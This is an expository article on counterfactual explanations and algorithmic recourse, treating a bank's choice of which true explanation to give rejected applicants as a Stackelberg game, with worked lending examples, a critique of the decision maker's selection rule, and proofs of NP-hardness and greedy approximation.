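# Recourse and explanation as a Stackelberg game between a decision maker and the person affected by a prediction

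## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and leader-follower games

When a bank turns down a loan application, it can tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. For example, it might tell an applicant who owes $3,250 that it would have approved the same application with a debt of $1,000. Machine learning researchers call such a statement a counterfactual explanation. If the applicant can feasibly reduce the debt to that level and so get the loan, the applicant has recourse.

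Most methods for generating counterfactual explanations search for the smallest or easiest change that would reverse the model's output. A newer approach treats the exchange as a game between two parties with their own interests. The decision maker, such as a bank, university or insurer, moves first by setting a decision rule and choosing what to tell the people it rejects. Each person then works out whether the suggested change is worth making. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. This framing lets researchers ask whether both sides benefit.

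### Predictions, decisions and explanations

A predictive model estimates something about a person, and a decision maker then decides how to act on that estimate. In lending, the estimate is usually the outcome probability P(y=1|x), the chance that someone with features x (such as income, debt and number of credit cards) repays the loan. The decision policy π(x) is the probability that the bank grants that person the loan. A bank can change its decision without changing the estimate, for instance by requiring a higher chance of repayment in a year when money is tight. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, give the example of a university that weighs a model's estimate of whether a student will finish the degree against the number of scholarships available and its commitments on diversity. They object that earlier work on counterfactual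 explanations explained predictions, although rejected people care about the decision.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) point out in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that recourse can also depend on the cutoff, since the same scoring model may leave a person able to reach a lenient cutoff but not a strict one.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions without disclosing how the model works. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. European law has since moved closer to this approach. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit assessment,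 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The court added that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

A counterfactual explanation can be true but useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and then asked what changes to each student's data would have produced an average prediction. For two of the five students they list, the answer included being white. This is good evidence that the network's output depends on race, but no student can act on it.

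Recourse therefore depends on what people can change. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) sorts features into three kinds. A bank balance is actionable, because its owner can change it directly. A birthplace is immutable. A credit score is a third kind, because a person can change it only indirectly, for example by paying debts on time. Some features can also change in only one direction, as with a doctorate, which a person can acquire but not give back. The survey also distinguishes two questions a rejected applicant might ask, which are what profile would have led to the loan and what actions would have led to that profile. Answering the second requires knowing how the features affect one another, and most of the methods surveyed answer only the first.

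### Minimum-cost recourse

Researchers choose among the changes open to a person by assigning each one a cost. The cost function c(x, x') gives the effort, money or time needed to move from features x to features x'. Ustun and colleagues require only that doing nothing costs nothing and that a larger change never costs less than a smaller one. One measure takes the largest percentile shift that any feature must undergo within the population. Unlike the distance between two profiles, which is usually the same in both directions, cost can depend on the direction of the change. Karimi and colleagues observe, for example, that spending 500 dollars is easier than saving 500 dollars.

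The standard problem is then to find the cheapest change that the model accepts:

$$\min_{x' \in F(x)} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = 1$$

Here F(x) is the set of profiles the person can feasibly reach from x, with immutable features held fixed, and f(x') = 1 means the model gives x' the favourable answer. A solution is the person's minimum-cost recourse. For the debtor above, it might be the cut to 1,000 dollars. Ustun and colleagues' version of that example comes from a hypothetical table in which the same person could instead go from five credit cards to three, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

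Sometimes the problem has no solution, which proves that the model offers the person no recourse. This can happen even with a very good model. Suppose a lender scores people on ten yes-or-no features, and only those with all ten are more likely than not to repay. The most accurate rule accepts exactly those people. If one of the ten features can't be changed, the rule will reject any applicant who lacks it, whatever else the applicant does. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff, Ustun and colleagues wrote the search as an integer program. In their experiments, a commercial solver took under a tenth of a second to find the easiest change or prove that no feasible change existed.

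Wachter and colleagues had used a softer version, which minimises the distance between the old profile and the new one plus a penalty for missing the target score. The weight on the penalty is raised until the score is close enough to the target. These two formulations remain the common starting points. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) treats actionable recourse in linear classification as the canonical case, and *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) again minimises a prediction penalty plus a distance, with protected traits held fixed.

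This problem accounts only for the applicant's interests. The bank appears only through the constraint f(x') = 1, which leaves out what the bank earns by lending to someone at x'. A change that makes repayment much more likely therefore counts the same as one that barely affects it, as long as the model approves both. Either closing two credit cards or paying off 2,250 dollars of debt may reverse the decision, but the bank could strongly prefer one over the other.

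The individual has no option to refuse in this formulation. The search returns the accepted profile that is easiest to reach, even when reaching it would take more effort than the loan is worth and a sensible applicant would do nothing. The formulation also omits the outcome y, so the solution does not show whether people who follow the advice go on to repay. These gaps may be tolerable in an audit that checks whether a model leaves people any way to reverse a rejection. They are harder to excuse when a bank has to choose which of several true explanations to give.

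### Moving first

A Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, has a leader who acts first and a follower who sees the leader's action before choosing. In the textbook case, two firms compete and one can fix its output before the other. A player's best response is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other has done. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show why the order of moves matters. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

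| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, since it gives the leader 1 instead of 0 against Left and 3 instead of 2 against Right. The follower therefore expects Up and plays Left, and each gets 1.

If the leader moves first, we can solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last move and working back. After Up, the follower prefers Left, which gives the leader 1. After Down, the follower prefers Right, which gives the leader 2. The leader therefore plays Down, and the payoffs are 2 for the leader and 1 for the follower. Moving first has doubled the leader's payoff and left the follower's unchanged.

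All of this depends on commitment, the leader's ability to stay bound to an announced action even when breaking it later would be to the leader's advantage. Once the follower has played Right, the leader would get 3 by switching to Up. If the leader can switch, the follower will expect it and play Left, so announcing Down without commitment achieves nothing. An applicant has the same reason to doubt a bank that promises a loan at a debt of 1,000 dollars, because the bank could move its cutoff after the applicant has paid down the debt, and the applicant could not recover the effort.

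The leader can do better still by committing to a lottery over its actions. In Conitzer's example, the leader plays Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49. The follower still chooses Right, which gives an average payoff of 0.51, compared with 0.49 for Left. The leader then averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Moving the probabilities closer to even raises the leader's average towards 2.5. The follower's average payoff falls to about 0.5, from 1 in both earlier versions.

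That last result matters for recourse because it shows that a leader can gain from commitment while the follower loses. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, worked out the exact conditions under which this happens in two-by-two games, comparing the follower's result with every equilibrium of the simultaneous version (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone). Committing to a single action can hurt the leader, as announcing Rock before a round of rock-paper-scissors would, but committing to the best available lottery over actions never leaves the leader worse off than simultaneous play, so long as the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The order of moves guarantees the follower nothing, so if a bank and its applicants both gain from recourse, the reason must be their particular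 payoffs.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists applied this kind of game to predictive models before they applied it to counterfactual explanations. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents would soon buy large numbers of books. The paper calls this gaming, which means using the rules to gain an unintended advantage without breaking them.

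The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that labels each person 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees f in full, knows the cost of every change, and may move from their original features x to another point before Jury applies f. Contestant's payoff is the label received minus the cost of moving. Going from −1 to 1 is a gain of 2, so Contestant moves to the lowest-cost accepted point if that cost is less than 2 and otherwise stays at x. Jury's payoff is the share of people whose final label matches the correct label for their original features.

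Suppose the school, playing Jury, wants to admit exactly the children from homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.02 on the same scale as the labels. A family will buy 99 books, for 1.98, but not 100. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, every household that owns at least one book can get in. The school should instead publish 199, which families with 100 books can just reach and families with 99 cannot. It then admits exactly the children it wanted, but families who started with between 100 and 198 books have to buy more to get places the school already meant them to have.

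The books example is easy to solve because the cost of each state does not depend on how a family got there. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for such costs, which they call separable. They also proved that for general costs even approximating Jury's best payoff is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), a paper about predictions that change the population they describe, still presents strategic classification as a Stackelberg game between Jury and Contestant.

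Two features of the model fit recourse badly. First, Jury scores itself against people's original features, so a change can never make anyone more deserving. This suits unread books much better than debt, since a borrower who has paid off 2,250 dollars may really have become a safer one. Second, the model assumes full disclosure, which few lenders practise.

### A game with one recommended point

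Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez note that earlier work on strategic behaviour assumed people could observe the entire model or decision policy. Decision makers have reasons not to disclose that much. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025) mention an insurer whose competitors could copy its pricing model without paying to develop it. They also doubt that customers would learn much from a model with billions of parameters.

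In Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's game, each rejected individual receives a single recommended profile, and knows neither the decision policy nor what other people were told. The individual therefore chooses only between that profile and staying put, whereas Contestant could search every accepted point for the one easiest to reach. Vo, Chau and colleagues assume the same behaviour and defend it as a minimal kind of rationality, arguing that people who do not know the model will avoid burdensome experiments with uncertain results. Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, allow the bank to recommend several profiles, but their applicants still choose only among those and their starting point. Assuming such a limited choice is plausible for someone facing an unfamiliar scoring system, but less so for an applicant with a well-informed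 broker.

The narrower disclosure also changes what the leader learns. A bank that publishes its rule in advance sees applicants only after they have adapted, so it can't distinguish between two people who started with very different debts and both now owe 1,000 dollars. If the bank instead explains a rejection, it already has the first application on file, as Vo, Reddy and colleagues stress.

Above all, the leader now decides which accepted profile the follower considers. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who owes 1,500 dollars or less, and that paying off each 1,000 dollars costs the applicant 0.4, on a scale where the loan is worth 1. An applicant who owes 3,250 dollars and knows the rule will reduce the debt to 1,500, at a cost of 0.7, and come out 0.3 ahead. If the bank says only that a debt of 1,000 dollars would secure the loan, which is true, the same applicant will reduce the debt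 to 1,000, at a cost of 0.9, and come out 0.1 ahead, while the bank gets a borrower with less debt. Now suppose a second applicant has the same debt but finds repayment harder, at a cost of 0.5 per 1,000 dollars. Reaching 1,500 would cost this applicant 0.875, which is less than the loan is worth, but reaching 1,000 would cost 1.125. Told only about the 1,000-dollar target, this applicant declines, and the bank loses a borrower it would have accepted at 1,500.

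## The game between a decision maker and a rejected applicant

In the debt example, the bank could make either of two true statements, and its choice determined who borrowed and how much effort they spent. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez built a game in which the decision maker's best choice among such statements follows a simple rule. The rule favours the decision maker, and whether it also benefits the applicant depends on assumptions outside their model.

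### The order of play

The game uses a finite list of profiles, x₁ to xₘ. Each person in the population has one profile, a combination of feature values such as an income bracket and a debt bracket. The number of profiles grows quickly as features are added (five features with ten levels each give 100,000), so Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that decisions rest on a few summary features, such as a credit score. For their credit card data, they sorted people's financial records into 100 clusters, then combined these with two marital statuses, four age groups and four education levels to get 3,200 profiles.

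Each profile x makes up a share P(x) of the population and has an outcome probability P(y=1|x). The outcome y is 1 if it is good for the decision maker and 0 otherwise. It occurs only after an acceptance, so a bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

The decision maker moves first by fixing a policy π and a set A of at most k profiles to use as explanations. π must accept every profile in A with certainty, so a person who changes to the profile they are given is guaranteed acceptance. When an applicant with profile xᵢ is rejected, the decision maker gives them one member of A, written E(xᵢ). The applicant either changes to E(xᵢ) or stays at xᵢ, and the decision maker then applies π to the resulting profile.

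Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use the example of the online simulator that some car insurers provide. A customer enters their details and learns whether they qualify for a particular deal. If they don't, the simulator could show them a profile that would qualify.

### When the applicant follows the advice

A person's benefit from having profile x is π(x), the chance of a favourable decision there. The game measures costs on the same scale, so a cost of 1 exactly cancels the gain from going from certain rejection to certain acceptance. The region of adaptation collects every profile that would be worth the move:

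$$R(x_i) = \{\, x_j : \pi(x_j) - c(x_i, x_j) \ge \pi(x_i) \,\}$$

If the policy always rejects a person's current profile xᵢ, an accepted profile belongs to the region R(xᵢ) if the cost of reaching it is at most 1. If the policy approves the current profile with probability 0.3, the limit is 0.7. The person's best response is to move to E(xᵢ) if it lies in R(xᵢ), and otherwise to stay. In an exact tie the person moves, which favors the decision maker.

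There is a small gap here, because the individual has to compare π at two profiles without knowing π. This doesn't matter when the policy is deterministic, since a rejected applicant knows that their current profile fails and the recommended one succeeds. If the policy accepts some profiles only some of the time, applicants would also need to know their current chance of acceptance. Vo, Chau and colleagues avoid the problem by having the decision maker disclose its predictions for both the current profile and the recommended one.

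### What the decision maker earns

Each acceptance costs the decision maker γ and brings in 1 if the outcome is good. Accepting someone with profile x therefore earns P(y=1|x) − γ on average, and rejecting them earns nothing. For a university, γ is the cost of educating a student, measured in graduates. If γ is 0.5, the university breaks even when half of the students it admits graduate.

The decision maker collects this payoff after people have responded, so it needs to know how many people end up with each profile. The new share at xⱼ is

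$$P(x_j \mid \pi, A) = P(x_j)\,\mathbb{1}[R(x_j) \cap A = \emptyset] + \sum_i P(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[E(x_i) = x_j \text{ and } x_j \in R(x_i)]$$

where the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first term counts people who started at xⱼ and had no explanation worth following. The sum counts people who received xⱼ as their explanation and found it worthwhile. (Someone who already has a profile in A counts as moving there at no cost.) The decision maker's utility is then an average over this shifted population:

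$$u(\pi, A) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid \pi, A)}\big[\pi(x)\,(P(y=1 \mid x) - \gamma)\big]$$

The applicants' costs do not appear in this expression and affect the decision maker only by determining which applicants move. The applicants' payoff does not depend on the outcome y, so a borrower who repays and one who defaults both receive a benefit of 1.

### An example with three groups

This invented example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic short. A bank has a break-even level γ of 0.5 and accepts three profiles, p1, p2 and p3. It rejects three groups of applicants, r1, r2 and r3, each making up 20% of the population. The remaining 40% already qualify and keep their current profiles, so they contribute the same amount to the bank's utility whatever the bank tells the rejected applicants. Getting the loan is worth 1 to an applicant.

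| Accepted profile | Outcome probability | Cost for r1 | Cost for r2 | Cost for r3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| p2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| p3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

At a cost of no more than 1, r1 can reach all three accepted profiles. The region of adaptation for r2 contains p2 and p3, and the region for r3 contains only p3.

For each move, the cells in the next table give the bank's payoff per applicant, followed by the applicant's surplus, which is 1 minus the cost.

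| | Move to p1 | Move to p2 | Move to p3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| r2 | 0.4, −0.3 | 0.25, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6 |
| r3 | 0.4, −0.6 | 0.25, −0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 |

Where the second number is negative, the applicant would decline and both sides would get 0. In every row, the bank's payoff rises from right to left while the applicant's falls. In a different population, the accepted profile that is easiest to reach might also be the safest for the bank.

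### Which explanation the applicant receives

Suppose the bank has already settled its policy and its set A. If it tells a rejected applicant about a profile outside their region of adaptation, the applicant stays put and the bank earns nothing. If it names a profile x′ inside the region, the applicant moves there and the bank earns P(y=1|x′) − γ. Since γ is the same for every profile, the bank does best by naming the acceptable profile with the highest outcome probability:

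$$E(x_i) = \arg\max_{x \in A \cap R(x_i)} P(y=1 \mid x)$$

The bank can apply this rule to one applicant at a time, because what it tells one person doesn't affect how anyone else responds. If no profile in A is worth moving to, every explanation leads to the same result, and Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez arbitrarily have the decision maker name the profile with the lowest cost. A bank whose only explanation was p1 would therefore tell r3 about a change with a cost of 1.6, which is accurate but doesn't help r3.

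The bank maximises the outcome probability, subject to the constraint that the applicant's cost isn't high enough to deter them. In minimum-cost recourse, the goal is to minimise that cost.

If A contains all three accepted profiles, the bank sends r1 to p1, r2 to p2 and r3 to p3. Averaged over the whole population, it earns 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.25 + 0.1) = 0.15 from people it would otherwise have rejected. The applicants' combined surplus is 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.12. Both sides do better than if the bank explained nothing.

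Oddly, however, r1 can change most easily but ends up with a surplus of only 0.2, while r3, which finds change hardest, keeps 0.3. This is because the bank asks more of r1, knowing that it can change more easily. If the bank had told r1 about p3, that group's surplus would have been 0.8 per person, and the bank would still have made a profit of 0.1 on each loan.

### Is the costlier explanation better for the applicant?

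Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez anticipate the complaint that this is selfish, and reply that the more demanding explanation leads to greater self-improvement, which is likely to leave the person better off in the long run. They add that the person would be willing to make either change, since both lie in the region of adaptation. Tsirtsis (2025) repeats the argument in *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work.

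As an illustration, they picked one person at random from those in the credit card data who would follow either kind of explanation. She was an unmarried student under 25 with a 16% risk of default. Under the minimum-cost explanation, she would cut her monthly bill by about $150 and limit high spending to two months in six, which lowers her risk to 13%. Under their own method, she would cut the bill by about $400, limit high spending to one month, and make slightly higher payments, which lowers her risk to 11%.

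The break-even level in that dataset was 0.85, so the student had just missed it at 0.84. The bank's expected margin is about 0.02 at the cheaper profile and 0.04 at the costlier one. The extra $250 a month in spending cuts doubles the bank's margin and lowers the student's risk of default by another two percentage points. She may well be better off as a result, or she may be going without things she needs. The data cover only her finances, so they don't show which is true.

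The paper's other evidence is weaker. To support the claim about long-term well-being, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez cite a chart from their experiments on synthetic data, but the chart plots the average cost that people incurred. It shows that their methods induce people to spend more effort than minimum-cost explanations do. They drew the outcome probabilities and costs at random and did not model how well people's lives went afterwards.

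An applicant's willingness to make a recommended change doesn't establish much either. It shows that the applicant prefers the change to doing nothing, which Vo, Chau and colleagues call a non-harmful response. They prove that any recommendation of this type leads to non-harmful responses if people respond as the model assumes, and in one of their simulations even random recommendations left nobody worse off. Meeting this standard is therefore little evidence that the bank's advice is good. For example, the applicant in r1 who accepts p1 doesn't know about p3.

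The defence therefore depends on whether a higher outcome probability is also good for the applicant. There is some reason to think it is for loans, since default usually hurts the borrower as well as the lender. Ustun and colleagues warned that giving consumers lists of changes that would flip a decision may lead to harm, and a loan that the borrower can't repay is an obvious example. At p3, four borrowers in ten default. If a default lowers the borrower's payoff by 0.75 on the scale of the example, the risk of default cancels the average surplus of applicants in r3, who would have done as well on average to ignore the advice. A bank that steers people towards safer profiles could therefore be helping them.

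Suppose applicants also gain w when the outcome is good rather than bad. For r1, moving to p1 instead of p3 costs an extra 0.6 and raises the probability of a good outcome by 0.3. Moving to p1 is therefore better for r1 only if w is more than 2, meaning that avoiding default is worth more than twice as much to the applicant as getting the loan. The bank recommends p2 to r2, but this is never r2's best option, because r2 does better at p3 if w is below 3 and at p1 if w is above 3.

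The result for r2 depends on the numbers chosen, but it points to an inconsistency in the defence. The region of adaptation comes from a payoff in which applicants care only about acceptance and cost, yet the defence assumes they also benefit from good outcomes. Applicants who recognised that benefit would accept costlier changes than the region allows, and the bank would have to recalculate their responses. If they don't recognise it, the argument becomes paternalistic, because the bank would be steering people towards something they undervalue. That can be justified, since people do underestimate the risks of debt, but here the bank makes that judgement and profits from it.

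The outcome probability can also rise in ways that don't benefit the applicant. In the data Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez used from LendingClub, an American online lender, applicants can change the size of the loan they request. Someone who asks for less money may be more likely to repay it, but they also receive less, and the model still gives the acceptance a value of 1. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identify a related problem in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Such explanations treat features as if they mattered only to the decision at hand, but a person's spending and working hours affect much else in their life. A cost function could in principle include those effects, but the bank would have to know about them.

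Barocas and colleagues also argue that these explanations give decision makers unchecked power. The selection rule is a clear example, because the applicant can't see which other true explanations the bank passed over. If a bank is confident that the costlier change is in the applicant's interest, it could disclose both options, with the default risk of each, and let the applicant choose. The student could then have decided whether two percentage points were worth $250 a month.

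### What the model assumes

The selection rule requires the decision maker to know each person's costs. In their experiments, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez used the percentile-shift measure of cost, multiplied by a factor for how hard change is. Real costs can differ between people who look identical on paper, as with the two debtors who each owed $3,250. The rule is sensitive to errors in the estimated costs because it tends to pick changes near the limit of what people will accept. In the three-group example, r2 would decline p2 if the true cost were 1.05 instead of the estimated 0.9, and would never learn that p3 was available for 0.4.

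Vo, Chau and colleagues drop this assumption and let the decision maker learn from experience who tends to comply. In their simulation with German credit data, 84% of applicants followed recommendations designed to make the lender's predictions more accurate, while all of them followed recommendations from simpler methods that balanced the applicant's predicted score against the size of the change. Tsirtsis tested how errors in the costs affect a related game in which the decision maker publishes its entire policy. The decision maker's utility fell as the errors grew, but planning for people's responses still beat a simple cutoff unless the errors were exceptionally large.

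Explanations also have to stay private. If someone in r1 hears about p3 from a friend in r3, they will choose p3 instead of p1, raising their own surplus from 0.2 to 0.8 and cutting the bank's payoff from 0.4 to 0.1. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested such leaks on the LendingClub data. With some probability, each person saw a second explanation drawn at random from A, and then followed whichever was better for them. Even when this probability was 0.9, the lender did clearly better than one that explained nothing. The test is fairly mild, though, because nobody saw more than one extra explanation, and applicants who compare notes in an online forum could see most of A.

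People in the game never look for other options on their own. Vo, Chau and colleagues argue that this assumption may hold in practice because a loan application can trigger a credit check and a fee, and insurers may limit repeated quotes. They also sketch a version in which people who turn down the recommendation sometimes try something else, but they note that proving anything about it would usually require the decision maker to know a great deal about how people behave. The assumption fits poorly with the car insurance simulator, where a customer can enter different details and see what happens. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez recognise the danger of such probing when they justify the cap k, partly on the grounds that an adversary could otherwise reconstruct the whole policy by posing as people with different profiles.

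Finally, the outcome probability for a profile must stay the same when new people move to it. Someone who moves from r1 to p1 must repay with probability 0.9, like the people already there. This fails if the move changes only the model's inputs. Tsirtsis keeps this assumption in the thesis and points to a more basic gap, which is that research on strategic behaviour in machine learning has remained largely theoretical. He writes that a dataset showing how people actually respond to a transparent policy would be of great value.

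## Choosing at most k explanations for a fixed decision policy

Once a bank has fixed its set A of explanations, it can easily decide which one to give each applicant, but choosing A is much harder. If the bank's policy accepts 200 profiles and the bank may use 20 of them as explanations, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez proved that finding the best set is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds it. They also showed that a simple method of adding one explanation at a time achieves a guaranteed share of the best possible utility.

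They first treat the policy π as fixed, so the decision maker chooses only the explanations:

$$\max_{A \subseteq \mathcal{P}_\pi,\; |A| \le k} u(\pi, A)$$

Here 𝒫_π is the set of profiles that π accepts with certainty, and |A| is the number of explanations in A.

### What the cap counts

Top-k selection here means choosing at most k distinct explanations for the whole population. With k = 20, a lender that rejects a million people could tell them about at most 20 different profiles in total, and each person would hear about only one. In their main experiments on real data, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez set k to 5% of the number of profiles, which allowed 20 explanations for the LendingClub data and 160 for the credit card data.

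The decision maker could instead show each applicant k alternatives and let them choose, as the model of Vo, Reddy and colleagues allows. If the bank in the three-group example showed everyone all three profiles, every group would choose p3, the easiest to reach. The bank's gain would fall from 0.15 to 0.06, and the applicants' surplus would rise from 0.12 to 0.34.

A bank that knows everyone's costs has no financial reason to offer such a menu. Vo, Chau and colleagues proved that a single recommendation per person can bring about any response that leaves that person no worse off, so the bank could recommend only the option it hopes the applicant will pick. The case for a menu is stronger when the bank is unsure of the costs, because an applicant who finds one target too demanding may still accept another.

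### Why a bank might limit its explanations

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez present the cap as a compromise between the duty to be transparent and the wish to protect trade secrets, since an outsider with enough explanations could reconstruct the policy. How quickly they could do so depends on the kind of explanation as well as the number.

In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept a person when a weighted sum of features reaches a cutoff. They proved that a single explanation can reveal the whole boundary between acceptance and rejection if it gives the nearest accepted profile by straight-line distance. For example, an applicant might score 2 for income and 1 for savings, and learn that the nearest accepted profile has scores of 4 and 2. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle,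 so the feature weights are proportional to the changes along that path. Here income rises by 2 and savings by 1, so the model must give income twice the weight of savings. With weights of 2 and 1, the cutoff is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10.

Other ways of measuring distance reveal less about the weights. If distance means the total change across features, the nearest accepted profile may differ in only one feature, which leaves the other weights uncertain. With p features, an outsider then typically needs p + 1 well-chosen queries. Otto and colleagues found that the number of queries doubles if explanations include a safety margin, so that a person who falls slightly short of the target is still accepted.

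Curved boundaries are harder to copy. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) considered an outsider who receives the nearest accepted profile as an explanation for each rejected application, and no explanation for accepted ones. If the accepted region is convex and smooth, the share of profiles that the outsider's copy gets wrong shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of explanations and d the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many explanations with three features and 32 times as many with eleven. Dissanayake and Dutta also point out that copying a model can help applicants, who could pool their explanations to judge their chances before making a formal application that might lower their credit score.

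These attacks depend on explanations at or near the decision boundary. In Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's game, the bank names the safest profile the applicant will adopt, which often lies well inside the accepted region and so reveals less about where the boundary is.

However, the cap is weak protection on its own, because every application also reveals a decision. An outsider who could apply under each of the 400 profiles in the LendingClub experiment would learn which ones the lender accepts without reading any explanations. Limiting the number of applications would do more to stop this than limiting the number of explanations. The cap can also reduce the lender's utility, since in this model a larger set of explanations never lowers it.

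### Why the best set is hard to find

If the bank ranks the accepted profiles by how much each would earn and takes the top k, it may miss the best set. Two explanations may both be excellent alone but appeal to the same applicants, in which case the second adds little. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez proved that this overlap makes the problem NP-hard by relating it to Set Cover, an NP-hard problem that asks whether some k sets from a given collection together include every element of a given list.

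Suppose there are six elements, numbered 1 to 6, and three sets: S₁ = {1, 2, 3}, S₂ = {4, 5, 6} and S₃ = {2, 3, 4, 5}. For k = 2 the answer is yes, because S₁ and S₂ together contain all six elements.

The proof turns any such puzzle into a lending problem. Each element becomes a group of rejected applicants with an outcome probability of γ, and all groups are the same size. Each set becomes an accepted profile that no applicant has initially, with an outcome probability of 1. Moving from an element to a set costs 0 if the set contains the element and 2 if it doesn't. Since acceptance is worth 1, applicants will move only to a set that contains their element.

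The bank earns 1 − γ from each applicant who moves and nothing from the rest. Its average utility therefore reaches 1 − γ only if everyone moves, which requires the sets it chose as explanations to cover every element. If its average utility is lower even with the best k explanations, no k sets cover all the elements. An efficient method for choosing explanations would thus also solve Set Cover efficiently.

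The proof covers the worst case, using an unusual population in which every change a person could make takes either no effort or too much to be worthwhile. The problem may be easier for real populations, and when it is small, the bank can check every possible set of explanations.

### Why each added explanation helps less

The bank's utility has a structure that makes good approximations possible. Write f(A) for the utility of using the set A under the fixed policy. If the policy accepts or rejects each profile with certainty, f(A) is a sum with one term for each rejected profile:

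$$f(A) = f(\emptyset) + \sum_{x_i \text{ rejected}} P(x_i)\, g_i(A), \qquad g_i(A) = \max_{x \in A \cap R(x_i)} P(y=1 \mid x) - \gamma$$

The term g_i(A) is 0 if A contains nothing worth moving to from xᵢ. The constant f(∅) is what the bank earns from people it already accepts.

Adding an explanation can't reduce any of these terms, because the bank can go on naming the explanation it named before. The function f is therefore monotone, meaning that a larger set never gives a lower value. It is also submodular, which means that an explanation adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set containing it:

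$$f(A \cup \{x\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{x\}) - f(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } x \notin B$$

For example, suppose the best target available to a group of applicants has an outcome probability of 0.6 under A and 0.75 under the larger set B. If they would also accept a new target with a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.3 per person under A but only 0.15 under B. A new target with a probability of 0.7 would add 0.1 under A and nothing under B. Each group's best target under B is at least as good as under A, so a new explanation can't add more under B than under A. The same is therefore true of the weighted sum over groups.

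The argument relies on the fixed policy, which keeps each region of adaptation R(xᵢ) the same as the set grows. It also relies on the bank choosing each applicant's target. Suppose the bank in the three-group example instead offered a public menu containing only p2. It would gain 0.10 from r1 and r2. If it added p3, both groups would switch to p3, r3 would also move to p3, and the bank's gain would fall to 0.06.

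Some policies accept certain profiles only part of the time. For these, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez add the condition that a profile with a higher outcome probability must never have a lower chance of acceptance. Without this condition, an explanation could lower the bank's payoff. For example, with γ at 0.5, a bank might accept a profile with an outcome probability of 0.95 only 90% of the time, but always accept another with an outcome probability of 0.6. Applicants who could move from the first profile to the second at a cost of less than 0.1 would do so, and the bank's average payoff from each of them would drop from 0.405 to 0.1.

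### The greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm starts with an empty set of explanations. At each step, it adds the accepted profile that most increases the bank's utility, given the explanations already in the set. It stops when the set has k explanations, and it never removes one it has chosen.

The algorithm can miss the best selection. In the lending problem built from the six-element puzzle, it chooses S₃ first because S₃ serves four of the six groups. Either of the other sets then adds only one more group, so the algorithm serves five groups, whereas S₁ and S₂ together would have served all six.

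Submodularity limits how far greedy can fall short. At any stage, adding all k explanations from the best set would bring the bank at least up to the best possible utility. Their separate contributions to the current set must add up to at least the remaining gap, so at least one of them would close 1/k of it. The algorithm takes the explanation that adds the most, so it does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k, which is always less than 1/e, or about 0.37. Writing A* for the best set, this gives

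$$f(A) \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) f(A^*) \approx 0.63\, f(A^*)$$

For k = 2, the same calculation guarantees 75%, and the five groups out of six are comfortably above that.

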